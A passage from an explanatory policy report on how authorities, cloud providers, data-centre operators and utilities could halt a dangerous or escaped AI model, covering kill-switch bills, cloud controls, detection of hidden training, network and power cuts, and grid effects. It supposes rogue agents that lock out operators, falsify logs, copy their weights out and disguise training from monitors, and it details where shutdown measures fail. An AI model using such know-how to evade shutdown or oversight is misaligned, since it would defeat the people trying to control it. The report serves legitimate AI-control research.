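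O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of its keys so that police could listen in with legal authorization. A researcher soon found a way around the government's access, and the project failed. The lesson was that building in access for the government creates a weakness that others may use.

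The comparison is weaker than it looks, because H.R. 9917 would leave control of the shutdown with the company. Officials would send an order, and the company's engineers would carry it out, mostly with controls they already have. An attacker who seized those controls could cause a serious outage, but that risk already exists. O'Grady's warning would apply much more strongly if CISA's rules required a direct connection from the government to each company's servers.

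Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a different failure in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. An order to those operators would achieve little. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. H.R. 9917 would help most when a company can stop its model but is reluctant to, or when it would not otherwise have built a reliable switch.

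Lieu also rejects the charge that the bill would hold back American AI. He says it would not slow model development, and compares it to crash testing for cars. His claim is believable, since the bill largely leaves training alone and a company that already has good controls would have little to add.

### The Senate's version and the bill's prospects

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers of advanced models sold in the United States to install an emergency shutdown mechanism. *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026) reports that the companies would decide when to use it. This avoids the danger of political misuse, but leaves the government without a remedy if a company refuses to use the mechanism or underestimates the risk to outsiders.

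In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology.

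Around the same time, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two other Senate AI bills. One of those two, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want a temporary pause in advanced AI development, which would cover the training runs that H.R. 9917 leaves out.

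H.R. 9917 is still in committee, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in 2026, but *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. That was a separate bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing in September. If H.R. 9917 has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

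### Powers in the European Union

The European Union already has a comparable power, though it was designed for product safety and not for emergencies measured in hours. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that does not comply with such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

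The procedure would normally take weeks. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the developer usually has at least 10 working days to give its views before the Commission acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The law therefore permits a same-day request in principle, but it does not provide a dedicated emergency procedure with a duty officer and a deadline. The Commission would also still need evidence and internal approval.

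Developers could provide early evidence. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise an initial report within two days when a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in H.R. 9917, but still too long to bring about a halt within hours.

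The AI Act also generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 is poorly suited to stopping a training run or an internal test. And because it concerns the European market, a developer ordered to withdraw a model could continue to serve customers elsewhere from the same American servers. Anthropic's response in June suggests that a company might withdraw a model everywhere if it could not separate its users in time, but filtering customers by country is much easier than filtering them by nationality.

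### The proposal Britain rejected

In Britain, supporters of an AI kill switch have focused on data centers. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order data centers to shut down and would require drills. Such an order would not depend on the AI developer's cooperation, and it could stop a training run or an unreleased model as easily as a public AI service. But it would also stop every other customer's work in the data center, perhaps including access to a hospital's records.

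The British government has rejected calls for an off switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. One weakness of any British switch, as the full headline suggests, is that the superintelligences would come from the United States. British ministers could not close data centers in Texas, and closing those in Britain would mainly cut off British users.

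This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker one against having it. An escaped agent could run copies of itself on rented servers in Britain even if its developer were based elsewhere, and a British order might then be the quickest way to stop those copies. Drills would be useful even without the new power, because they would show whether officials could find the right data centre and reach its operator outside working hours.

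## Can a cloud provider or data center operator stop a model it does not own?

A cloud provider can usually stop a customer's machines within minutes, whatever they are running and whether or not the customer agrees. SB 1047 would have required the operators of the largest clusters to have this ability, and the British amendment relies on data centers having it. Knowing which machines to stop is harder, because a provider rarely knows what its customers are computing.

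### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and privacy policies to list what cloud providers record about their customers. A provider knows who pays, which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, how much power the machines draw, and how much traffic passes between them. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code, data or model weights, because they design their services to keep these confidential.

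Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as "highly feasible", but thought a provider could not cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. That is still broadly true of rented machines, though not of services such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 without inspecting anybody's code.

A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines, so it sees less than a cloud provider. It knows whose equipment is in each locked cage, how much electricity the equipment uses and which network cables run to it. It doesn't run the software that manages the machines, so its ways of stopping them are mostly physical.

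### From one account to a whole hall

Providers have several ways to stop a customer, and each one leaves something running or cuts off something unrelated.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Sign-ins, management commands and new rentals | Machines already running, unless the provider stops them too | Everything else the customer keeps in the account |
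| Ending its machines | The computation on them | Copies in other accounts, and files on separate disks | Users of any other program on those machines |
| Blocking its network | Contact with the outside world | The computation itself | Everyone who uses the customer's services |
| Isolating a hall | All outside contact or all computation there, depending on the method | Copies at other sites | Every tenant in the hall |

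If a provider starts by shutting down a customer's machines, the customer's software may treat the loss as a fault and rent replacements. It is safer to block the machines' traffic, suspend the account's ability to rent more, shut down the machines, and then lock their disks. Locking the disks preserves the evidence and prevents anyone from restarting the model.

Suspending an AI developer's account could cut off more than the dangerous model, because the account may also hold all the developer's other models, its customer records and the monitoring software its engineers need during the emergency. Heim and colleagues also describe milder steps, such as turning off one workload or giving the customer fewer chips, but the provider then needs to know which workload is dangerous.

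Commands to stop machines occasionally fail. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a fault that disrupted the termination of Spot machines worldwide during an incident lasting 8 hours and 42 minutes. Spot machines are discounted rentals that Google may take back at any time, so they were the ones it most expected to be able to stop at short notice.

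### Finding the right machines

Suppose a hospital is under attack and its logs record the internet address sending the commands. The company that owns the address can look up which customer was using it at that moment, which in a simple case takes one phone call and one search.

Many cases are more complicated. The customer may be a reseller that rents machines in bulk and rents them out to hundreds of clients, so the provider knows the reseller's name but not the client's. Several customers may share one server or one outgoing address. An attacker may have accounts with five providers, each of which sees only a fifth of the activity. The provider can still act in all these cases, but it must either make more calls first or cut off many innocent customers.

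Confidential computing adds another obstacle. The chip keeps a job's memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot see which model is running, though the host can still end the job. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology will eventually let customers prove facts about their work, such as which model they have deployed, without revealing the rest. A provider could then stop one model and leave the customer's other jobs running.

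### Telling AI workloads apart from outside

A provider may be able to tell what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out in 2024 because it kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with characteristic traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Earlier classifiers had identified types of AI model from data about the machines with about 95 percent accuracy. However, the researchers who built them had mostly run the jobs themselves, and a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a classification leads to a report to a regulator.

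Training is harder to detect when customers disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using readings from the chips' built-in sensors. They disguised 59 of their 93 training workloads as inference or non-AI work. According to a summary in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the method identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but with only 43 to 87 percent accuracy on the hardest types of job when they were disguised.

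The readings are also only as trustworthy as whoever supplies them. This matters when the provider and the developer are the same company, as when Google trains Gemini on its own machines. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that an operator could invent the sensor data, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. The paper instead proposes that an outside inspector attach its own current probe to the chip's power supply.

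Kimpson and colleagues take the measurement further out, at a power meter for the whole facility. The chips in a synchronous training run use more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing. The frequency of a training run drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the method tracks the most likely path of the frequency over time instead of looking for a fixed one.

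In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes when nobody was hiding them. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the hidden runs. Small training runs disguised this way also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

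A fast answer from such a meter is less reliable than a slow one. The five-minute test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and a day contains 288 five-minute periods:

false alarms per site = 288 × 0.01 ≈ 3 a day

The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm every three years at each site. But a regulator who waits a day for it cannot halt the run within hours of its start. All the evidence comes from simulations, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter.

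The more basic limitation is that these methods can detect training but can't identify a particular model. They could help enforce a ban on training or check a developer's claim to have stopped a run, since the beat should disappear when the run stops. They would be little help in finding an escaped agent, which needs only inference.

### Small jobs and customer identity

Counting computing power has the same weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits based on this formula:

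operations = peak speed of each chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and is 40 percent utilized, eight chips perform about 2.8 × 10^20 operations in a day. That is less than three millionths of the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model. A cloud provider could not tell from the total whether those eight chips were running an escaped agent or a small company's chatbot. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also expresses doubt that cloud providers will be able to spot misuse from the amount of computing it takes.

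Banks must identify their customers under "know your customer" rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes applying the same principle to anyone using more than a set amount of computing power. Cloud providers would check the customer's identity and plans, log their use, and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they had not verified. For an emergency halt, the main benefit is that a provider who has traced an attack to an account would also have a real name and somebody to call.

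President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American clouds, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats the order as a precedent, but points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others or go to another country.

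Sharing information among providers would make that harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a common platform where providers would report each customer's usage twice a year. Reports that infrequent could reveal a long training run but would not help in an emergency. A shared system that could be used to identify, within minutes, who was using an address at a given time would help more, but it would also be a powerful surveillance tool and would need strict limits on who could query it.

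Identity checks are also designed for cases where the customer is the problem. In the cyber-operations scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the rogue agent creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so it would pass every check. The firm would at least be easy to find and have good reason to cooperate once it believed the warning.

### What two cloud outages show about speed

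Accidents give some idea of how fast a cloud's control plane can stop things. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, including the software that manages rented machines. Two copies of an automated program updated the database's network address at nearly the same time. One overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, which the other then deleted as out of date. This left the database with no address, so nothing could make a new connection to it.

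| Pacific time | After the fault | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Oct. 19, 11:48 pm | 0 | New connections to the database fail, and errors begin in renting machines |
| Oct. 20, 12:38 am | 50 min | Engineers find the source of the fault |
| 1:25 am | 1 h 37 min | Customers can sign in to the management website normally again |
| 2:25 am | 2 h 37 min | Engineers restore the address, but renting machines still fails |
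| 2:40 am | 2 h 52 min | Customers can file support requests again |
| 5:28 am | 5 h 40 min | Some new rentals succeed |
| 1:50 pm | 14 h 2 min | Renting machines works normally |
| 2:20 pm | 14 h 32 min | AWS's main recovery is complete |

The fault took effect at once, but machines that customers had already rented kept working throughout. A training run or an escaped agent on those machines could have continued all night, although the agent would have had trouble renting more in that region. Breaking the control plane is therefore a good way to keep a model from getting more machines, but it does little to stop what is already running.

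An outage like this could even interfere with a halt. As the AWS outage went on, servers lost their connection to the management software, and the rented machines on them could not change state until it was renewed. This presumably affected commands to stop machines as well as to start them. For almost three hours, customers also could not file support requests, which are one way a developer might ask AWS to shut something down.

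Google's outage of June 12, 2025 spread much further. A faulty policy setting reached every region within seconds and crashed the software that checks incoming requests, according to Cyber Security News. Again, machines already running kept going. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had deployed a "red button" to disable the faulty part. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), a copy of Google's first notice, shows that all regions but one recovered after two hours and the last after three.

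A planned halt should go better than these accidents, because the engineers would choose what to stop and their tools would still work. The 40 minutes are still a useful benchmark for a global change, because Google's engineers knew what was wrong for most of that time, had a switch for it, and had strong reason to hurry.

### Cutting the power inside the building

If the software controls fail, or nobody trusts them, the operator can cut the power by hand with an emergency power-off, typically a covered red button near the exit of a computer room. It disconnects the equipment from the electricity supply and the batteries, and usually turns off the cooling. In a grid outage, by contrast, batteries and backup generators are supposed to keep the equipment running.

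A data center's emergency power-off button is meant for fires and electrocutions, so anyone in the room can press it without a password. Staff are normally allowed to use it only when someone is in danger, and some operators avoid installing one because accidental presses have caused outages. An official who wanted to use it to stop an AI model would have to persuade somebody in the building to break those rules, or have a legal order and someone to deliver it. If the operator refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court.

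An accidental power loss at a large cloud site in London stopped all computation in the affected halls, which no control-plane fault had done. On October 20, 2026, an underground cable failed and the generators did not start, according to an incident report from Google Cloud (2026). The batteries lasted about seven minutes, and then the servers, storage and network equipment all lost power.

Restarting took much longer than stopping. Power returned to the halls after 80 minutes, but the storage devices had shut down in the middle of their work and needed checking. Engineers held back other services to avoid losing data, and most customers waited 6 hours and 8 minutes. Cutting power during a training run could similarly leave a checkpoint half written, forcing the developer to go back to an earlier one. An operator with a few minutes to spare should therefore let the machines shut down in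 an orderly way.

In July 2026, an electrical fault stopped the cooling at a Google Cloud site in the Netherlands, and staff powered down servers, storage and network switches before the heat could damage them (w.media, *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone*, 2026). The outage still lasted almost 15 hours. Many data centers can also switch off individual racks remotely, which affects far fewer customers than pressing the red emergency power-off button if the operator knows which racks to switch off.

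The London failure also showed why shutting down one building may not halt a model. Nine minutes after the servers went offline, Google's systems and its customers' software began moving work to other sites. One service sent new jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Cloud companies build this failover so that customers hardly notice when a building fails, and it would also apply to a model running on the same system. An operator has to disable the failover before cutting the power, or the model may start up again at another site.

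### One missed cable

Cutting a building's network connections is less destructive. The operator can unplug the fiber cables, turn off router ports, or withdraw the routes that tell the rest of the internet how to reach its addresses. One command can withdraw many routes at once. In February 2026, a cleanup job at the network company Cloudflare misread an empty value and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, causing a six-hour outage, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

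Disconnecting a data center from outside networks may hardly affect a training run on that one site. If the site is running an agent, disconnection gives people time to investigate, but only if every link is cut, which is difficult because data centers are designed to stay connected. A large site typically has fiber from several carriers, entering at different points so that one accidental cut cannot disconnect it. It may also have private links to the provider's other sites and a separate management network that engineers use when the main one fails.

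Suppose that a site has six connections and the operator cuts five. The sixth can carry 10 gigabits a second. A compressed model of 500 gigabytes, about the size of Mistral Large 4, is 4,000 gigabits:

time to copy the weights = 4,000 ÷ 10 = 400 seconds

A complete copy of the model could be sent elsewhere in under seven minutes. Even over a slow backup link of 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take only about 11 hours, and an agent would need almost no bandwidth to send commands or stolen passwords. Cutting five-sixths of the connections would therefore give much less than five-sixths of the protection of cutting them all.

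The operator also has to keep one network connection open for itself so that remote engineers can send shutdown commands and check that the machines have stopped. Otherwise, somebody has to go to the site. The safest option is a management network that customers' machines cannot reach, as long as the agent has not already broken into it.

### One model on several clouds

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to stop 1,000 copies of a closed model at 18 sites. Some copies run on the developer's own service, and two clouds, Cloud A and Cloud B, offer the model to their customers. A reseller is licensed to run copies on machines it rents from Cloud B, and one corporate customer has a private copy in a colocation building. The times are invented and count from the decision to halt.

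| Where the copies run | Copies | Who must act | How to check | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service, 3 sites | 400 | The developer | Send test requests and confirm that the chips are idle | 15 minutes |
| Cloud A's model service, 8 sites | 300 | Cloud A | Test every region and count the loaded copies | 1 hour |
| Cloud B's model service, 5 sites | 250 | Cloud B | The same | 1½ hours |
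| Reseller's rented machines, 1 site | 40 | The reseller, or Cloud B | Match the reseller's records to running machines | 3 hours |
| Customer's own racks, 1 site | 10 | The customer, or the building's operator | Send someone to look | 6 hours |

Making these calls one after another would take almost 12 hours. If the developer makes them all at once, the halt takes six hours. Coverage reaches 95 percent after an hour and a half, but stopping the last 10 copies takes as long as stopping all the others combined. If those 10 can copy themselves, the developer should call about them first.

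If the reseller does not answer, Cloud B must either wait or suspend all of the reseller's machines, including those used by unrelated clients, because it cannot tell which ones run the model. The developer could prevent this problem by requiring resellers to keep the model in a separate account. It could also require customers with private copies to name someone who will answer the phone at night.

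Checking needs preparation too, because the companies need logs to find any use that test requests miss. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google's model platform always logs administrative changes but logs data access only if someone has turned that logging on. Otherwise, part of the evidence will be missing.

Finally, each provider has to know that the caller is genuine. A criminal could use a fake call to shut down a competitor or a hospital's supplier, so a careful provider will refuse to act until it has verified the caller's identity. The companies can agree on contacts and proof of identity beforehand, and they should not depend on one company's software to reach each other. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 disrupted Teams and Outlook for more than 24 hours, and Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations affected.

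## Would cutting the electricity stop the computers?

Most data centers would keep computing through a power cut, because they have batteries and generators for that purpose. Large groups of data centers in Virginia have suddenly left the grid three times since 2024, and they switched to backup power each time. A power cut is still appealing as a last resort when nobody else can or will stop a model, because an electric utility can cut off a data center without help from the AI developer, the cloud provider or anyone in the building.

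### From the power line to the chip

A large data center usually gets its power from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and the current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries, on its way to the servers. Breakers on the grid act very quickly. When a line failed in northern Virginia in July 2026, breakers disconnected it within a twentieth of a second (two to three cycles of the alternating current), according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from the local utility, Dominion, and the regional grid operator, PJM.

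In the first second after a cut, the servers draw on stored energy. According to *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, capacitors inside the servers respond within milliseconds and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) responds in under a second. *Incident Review*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes several kinds of UPS. Some are central units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts, and others are small units in individual racks. In a rotary UPS, a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

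The batteries usually last only minutes, but the backup generators normally take over within the first minute. By the end of the first day, the site depends on the fuel in its tanks. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental agency, reports that a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, left data centers on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025.

Backup power sometimes fails, as it did at Google Cloud's London site in October 2026, and AI may make such failures more common. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power use are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling equipment. Some companies may also buy fewer generators for training than for customer services, since they can resume an interrupted training run from a checkpoint. At such a site, a power cut could stop training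 within minutes, but officials would need to know beforehand which machines had no backup.

### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. The line's breakers opened, then closed several times to reconnect it, causing six voltage drops within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centers have equipment that switches them to backup power after a set number of drops, typically three within a minute. At the third drop, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid.

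The data centers' own equipment, not the utility's, transferred the load off the grid. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate connections that each lost between 2 and 85 MW, spread across 25 to 30 substations. Staff have to reconnect a site by hand after this kind of transfer, which helps explain why most of the load stayed off the grid for hours.

The July 2026 event was larger. Poorly tightened bolts had apparently caused part of a line to overheat, and a conductor pulled loose. About 24 seconds after the line first opened, 2,970 MW of demand disconnected from the grid. The voltage rose as a result, causing another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The net drop was about 3,800 MW, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area. PJM called it the largest such event in its history.

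| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Most of it after hours | Within 30 minutes |

About 1,500 MW of load also left the grid in a similar event in February 2025. Grid instruments measure electricity, not computation, so these figures do not prove that every server stayed on. But the sites had moved to working backup supplies, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running, in their Brown University white paper on stopping a rogue AI. The same backup equipment would have taken over if a utility had cut the sites off deliberately.

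### How long a 300-megawatt site could run

Suppose a 300 MW site loses its grid connection at full load. Its tanks hold 1 million gallons of diesel, and its generators burn 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. These figures are assumptions, and real reserves vary by site.

fuel burned per hour = 300 × 70 = 21,000 gallons

running time = 1,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 48 hours

If a tanker truck carries 7,500 gallons, the site needs about 67 deliveries a day to keep running indefinitely. That many trucks would be easy to see and fairly easy to stop. But stopping them would make no difference for the first two days, and the operator could make the fuel last longer by turning off some of the machines.

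| After the grid connection opens | How long the remaining computers run |
|---|---|
| The generators fail to start | Minutes |
| All 300 MW keep running, with no refueling | 2 days |
| Half the load keeps running, with no refueling | 4 days |
| Only 3 MW keeps running, with no refueling | More than 6 months |
| Trucks keep refueling the site | Until the equipment breaks down |

The 3 MW case matters most for an escaped agent. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four GPUs. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 3 MW could power about 375 copies. The generators would need servicing long before six months had passed, but an emergency lasting hours would be over by then.

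To stop the computers within hours, someone would have to shut down the generators as well as cut the grid supply. That person would probably need to be inside the building or have access to its control system, and could then turn off the servers just as easily. So cutting the grid supply adds little if the data center's operator cooperates, and may achieve almost nothing for days if the operator doesn't.

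### Sites with their own power plants

Some planned data centers would generate most of their own power instead of drawing it from the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites Occam Edge's count of 12 such projects, with a combined capacity of about 10,600 MW, or nearly 900 MW each on average. Companies have announced this capacity but not necessarily built it, and a regulator in New Mexico has already rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest projects, a 2,500 MW campus for Oracle.

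At a site with its own gas turbines, the pipeline company could cut the power by closing a valve, much as a utility could by opening a breaker. But these sites can have backup too. In July 2026, the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia were down for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators. If a site also has a grid connection, officials would have to cut both the gas and the grid power, then wait for the diesel to run out.

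### Could officials lawfully cut the power?

In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state authorities in the US could legally cut its electricity quickly. They consider a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer cannot turn off. They don't base their conclusion on a threat to civilization, because officials might then ignore the legal obstacles.

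In one scenario, a commercial hacking agent that would escape the proposed AI Kill Switch Act runs in rented data center space and sends its owner falsified logs. By the time anyone notices, it is extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapting faster than the people defending against it.

Cutting the power is the last of their six steps because it is the most disruptive and least precise. They think the earlier steps could fail if the developer is unwilling or unable to act, if the AI system has turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. An ordinary malfunction or a criminal's misuse of a model is easier to deal with because officials can order the model's owner to act.

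They then identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. An agent is hard to locate partly because it needs so few chips that it could be in any of a great many small, inconspicuous places. The agent in the example might occupy a few racks in a building full of other companies' machines, which would also lose their grid supply.

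Utilities normally disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or unsafe wiring, and it is legally uncertain whether they could do so because of a tenant's software. A data center that pays on time could sue the utility for cutting it off, so the utility's lawyers would want a clear order from someone with the authority to give it.

The federal government's main emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is poorly suited to shutting computers down. It lets the Energy Department order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity. According to Spotlight PA (2026), the department has generally used it to let power plants run as much as they can when demand is high. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review essay, describes presidents' growing use of such powers, including a May 2025 order that stopped a utility from retiring a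 Michigan power plant. An administration might try to extend the section further to cover an escaped AI. But it would be using a law about supplying electricity to cut electricity off, and a cautious utility might wait for a judge's approval before complying.

Partly for this reason, Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback at best. A court can order the data center's operator to turn off the servers, the batteries and the generators together. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm.

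Even so, the government would need to know which building to name, have a legal claim against whoever runs it, and show some evidence that the agent was there. Falsified logs would make this harder. A judge who had never seen such a case might reasonably ask for more proof, and a day could easily pass before anyone turned anything off. Lawyers could shorten the delay by drafting the papers in advance and agreeing which agency would file them.

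The white paper also excludes agents that can move to other machines faster than people can find them and issue an order. Cutting the power is unlikely to work at all against such agents. The paper's conclusion is therefore convincing for the case it was meant for, a system that stays in one place, but this is one of the easier cases. Many colocation operators would presumably act without a court order once they believed the warning.

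### Laws that already let grid operators cut off large users

When a grid runs short of electricity, its operator can order utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole system from collapsing, which engineers call firm load shed. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* extended the practice to data centers. It requires utilities to have a procedure for curtailing large users that connect to the transmission grid after 2025, and to install any necessary equipment before those users connect. Certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities are exempt.

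The law also lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, have utilities require some large sites to start their backup generators or use less power once ERCOT has used nearly all its other options. This applies to sites with enough backup generation for at least half their demand, and normally only to those of 75 MW or more that request a new or larger connection. A separate, voluntary program pays large users to reduce their demand.

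| Measure in Texas | Notice to the data center |
|---|---|
| Curtailment during firm load shed | No fixed period, but the utility confers with the customer if feasible |
| Order to run backup generators or cut demand | "Reasonable notice" that such an order may come |
| Paid, voluntary reduction | At least 24 hours |
| State commission's July 2026 order for one 260 MW site | 60 minutes "when practicable" |

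The July 2026 order is the most demanding. Utility Dive reports that the state's utility commission approved a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it can drop its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by opening a physical breaker if necessary. The developer, Crusoe, had argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. Even if the 30 minutes began only after an hour's notice, the site would be off the grid within 90 minutes.

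However, a data center can keep running on backup power after it is disconnected from the grid. The Texas rules are meant to save electricity for other customers, so it does not matter to ERCOT whether the computers stop or run on diesel. According to Utility Dive's summary of the law, sites in the voluntary program may also switch to backup generation. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks the July order means that data centers built this way now essentially need full backup. If he is right, a rule that makes data centers easier to disconnect will also make their computers more likely to keep running afterward.

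These Texas powers apply when electricity is short, and none was written for a dangerous AI model. Using one to stop an AI agent when there is no shortage would invite a lawsuit. The breakers, contacts and procedures could still be useful if lawmakers authorized their use in an AI emergency and extended the order to cover the generators.

### What a mass shutdown would do to the grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If many data centers disconnect at once, the plants produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, mostly near the data centers that disconnected. Either change can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. Mark Christie, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), warned in The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) that the system could now be "crashed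 from the load side". Behr's *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (2026) reports that NERC has warned of cascading outages if the largest data centers remain unregulated.

In July 2026, PJM's operators needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. A loss several times larger is harder to judge. That event raised the frequency by roughly 0.09 Hz for 3.8 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts), so a simple extrapolation gives:

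rise in frequency per GW = 0.092 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 0.024 Hz

loss needed for a rise of 0.5 Hz = 0.5 ÷ 0.024 ≈ 21 GW

Power plants in the eastern United States generally have to stay connected at frequencies up to about 60.5 Hz, so frequency alone might not cause a collapse until the loss reached some 20 GW. This estimate is crude because the grid's response depends on which plants are running. Voltage could cause trouble at a much smaller loss in a place like northern Virginia, where many data centers are close together. In July 2026, high voltage from the first wave of disconnections caused the second.

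Halting the models through software would create much the same problem. Idle chips use far less power than busy ones, so demand would fall sharply if every large developer stopped its models in the same minute. Anyone planning a halt on that scale should call the grid operators first so they can reduce generation in time.

Operators could also disconnect sites in stages. The two main groups of data centers in northern Virginia together use at most about 6,400 MW. If operators disconnected 1,500 MW every 15 minutes, the last of the five steps would come an hour after the first. This is probably slow enough for the grid, but it would give an agent at the last sites disconnected an hour to copy itself elsewhere. Cutting every site's network connections at the start, which hardly affects power use, and then shutting down the machines in stages would be safer.

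Proposed grid rules may make a planned shutdown somewhat easier. An August draft of NERC's rules would register the owners and operators of data centers that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100,000 volts or more, according to Wharton. Officials with access to that register could quickly find out whom to call about a large training site, but they would have no such list for the many smaller sites where an escaped agent could run. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve requirements that would keep data centers connected through brief disturbances (PJM, 2026), and that NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month. Staying connected through a voltage dip of a few milliseconds would not prevent a deliberate disconnection.

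## Could chips be built to stop on command?

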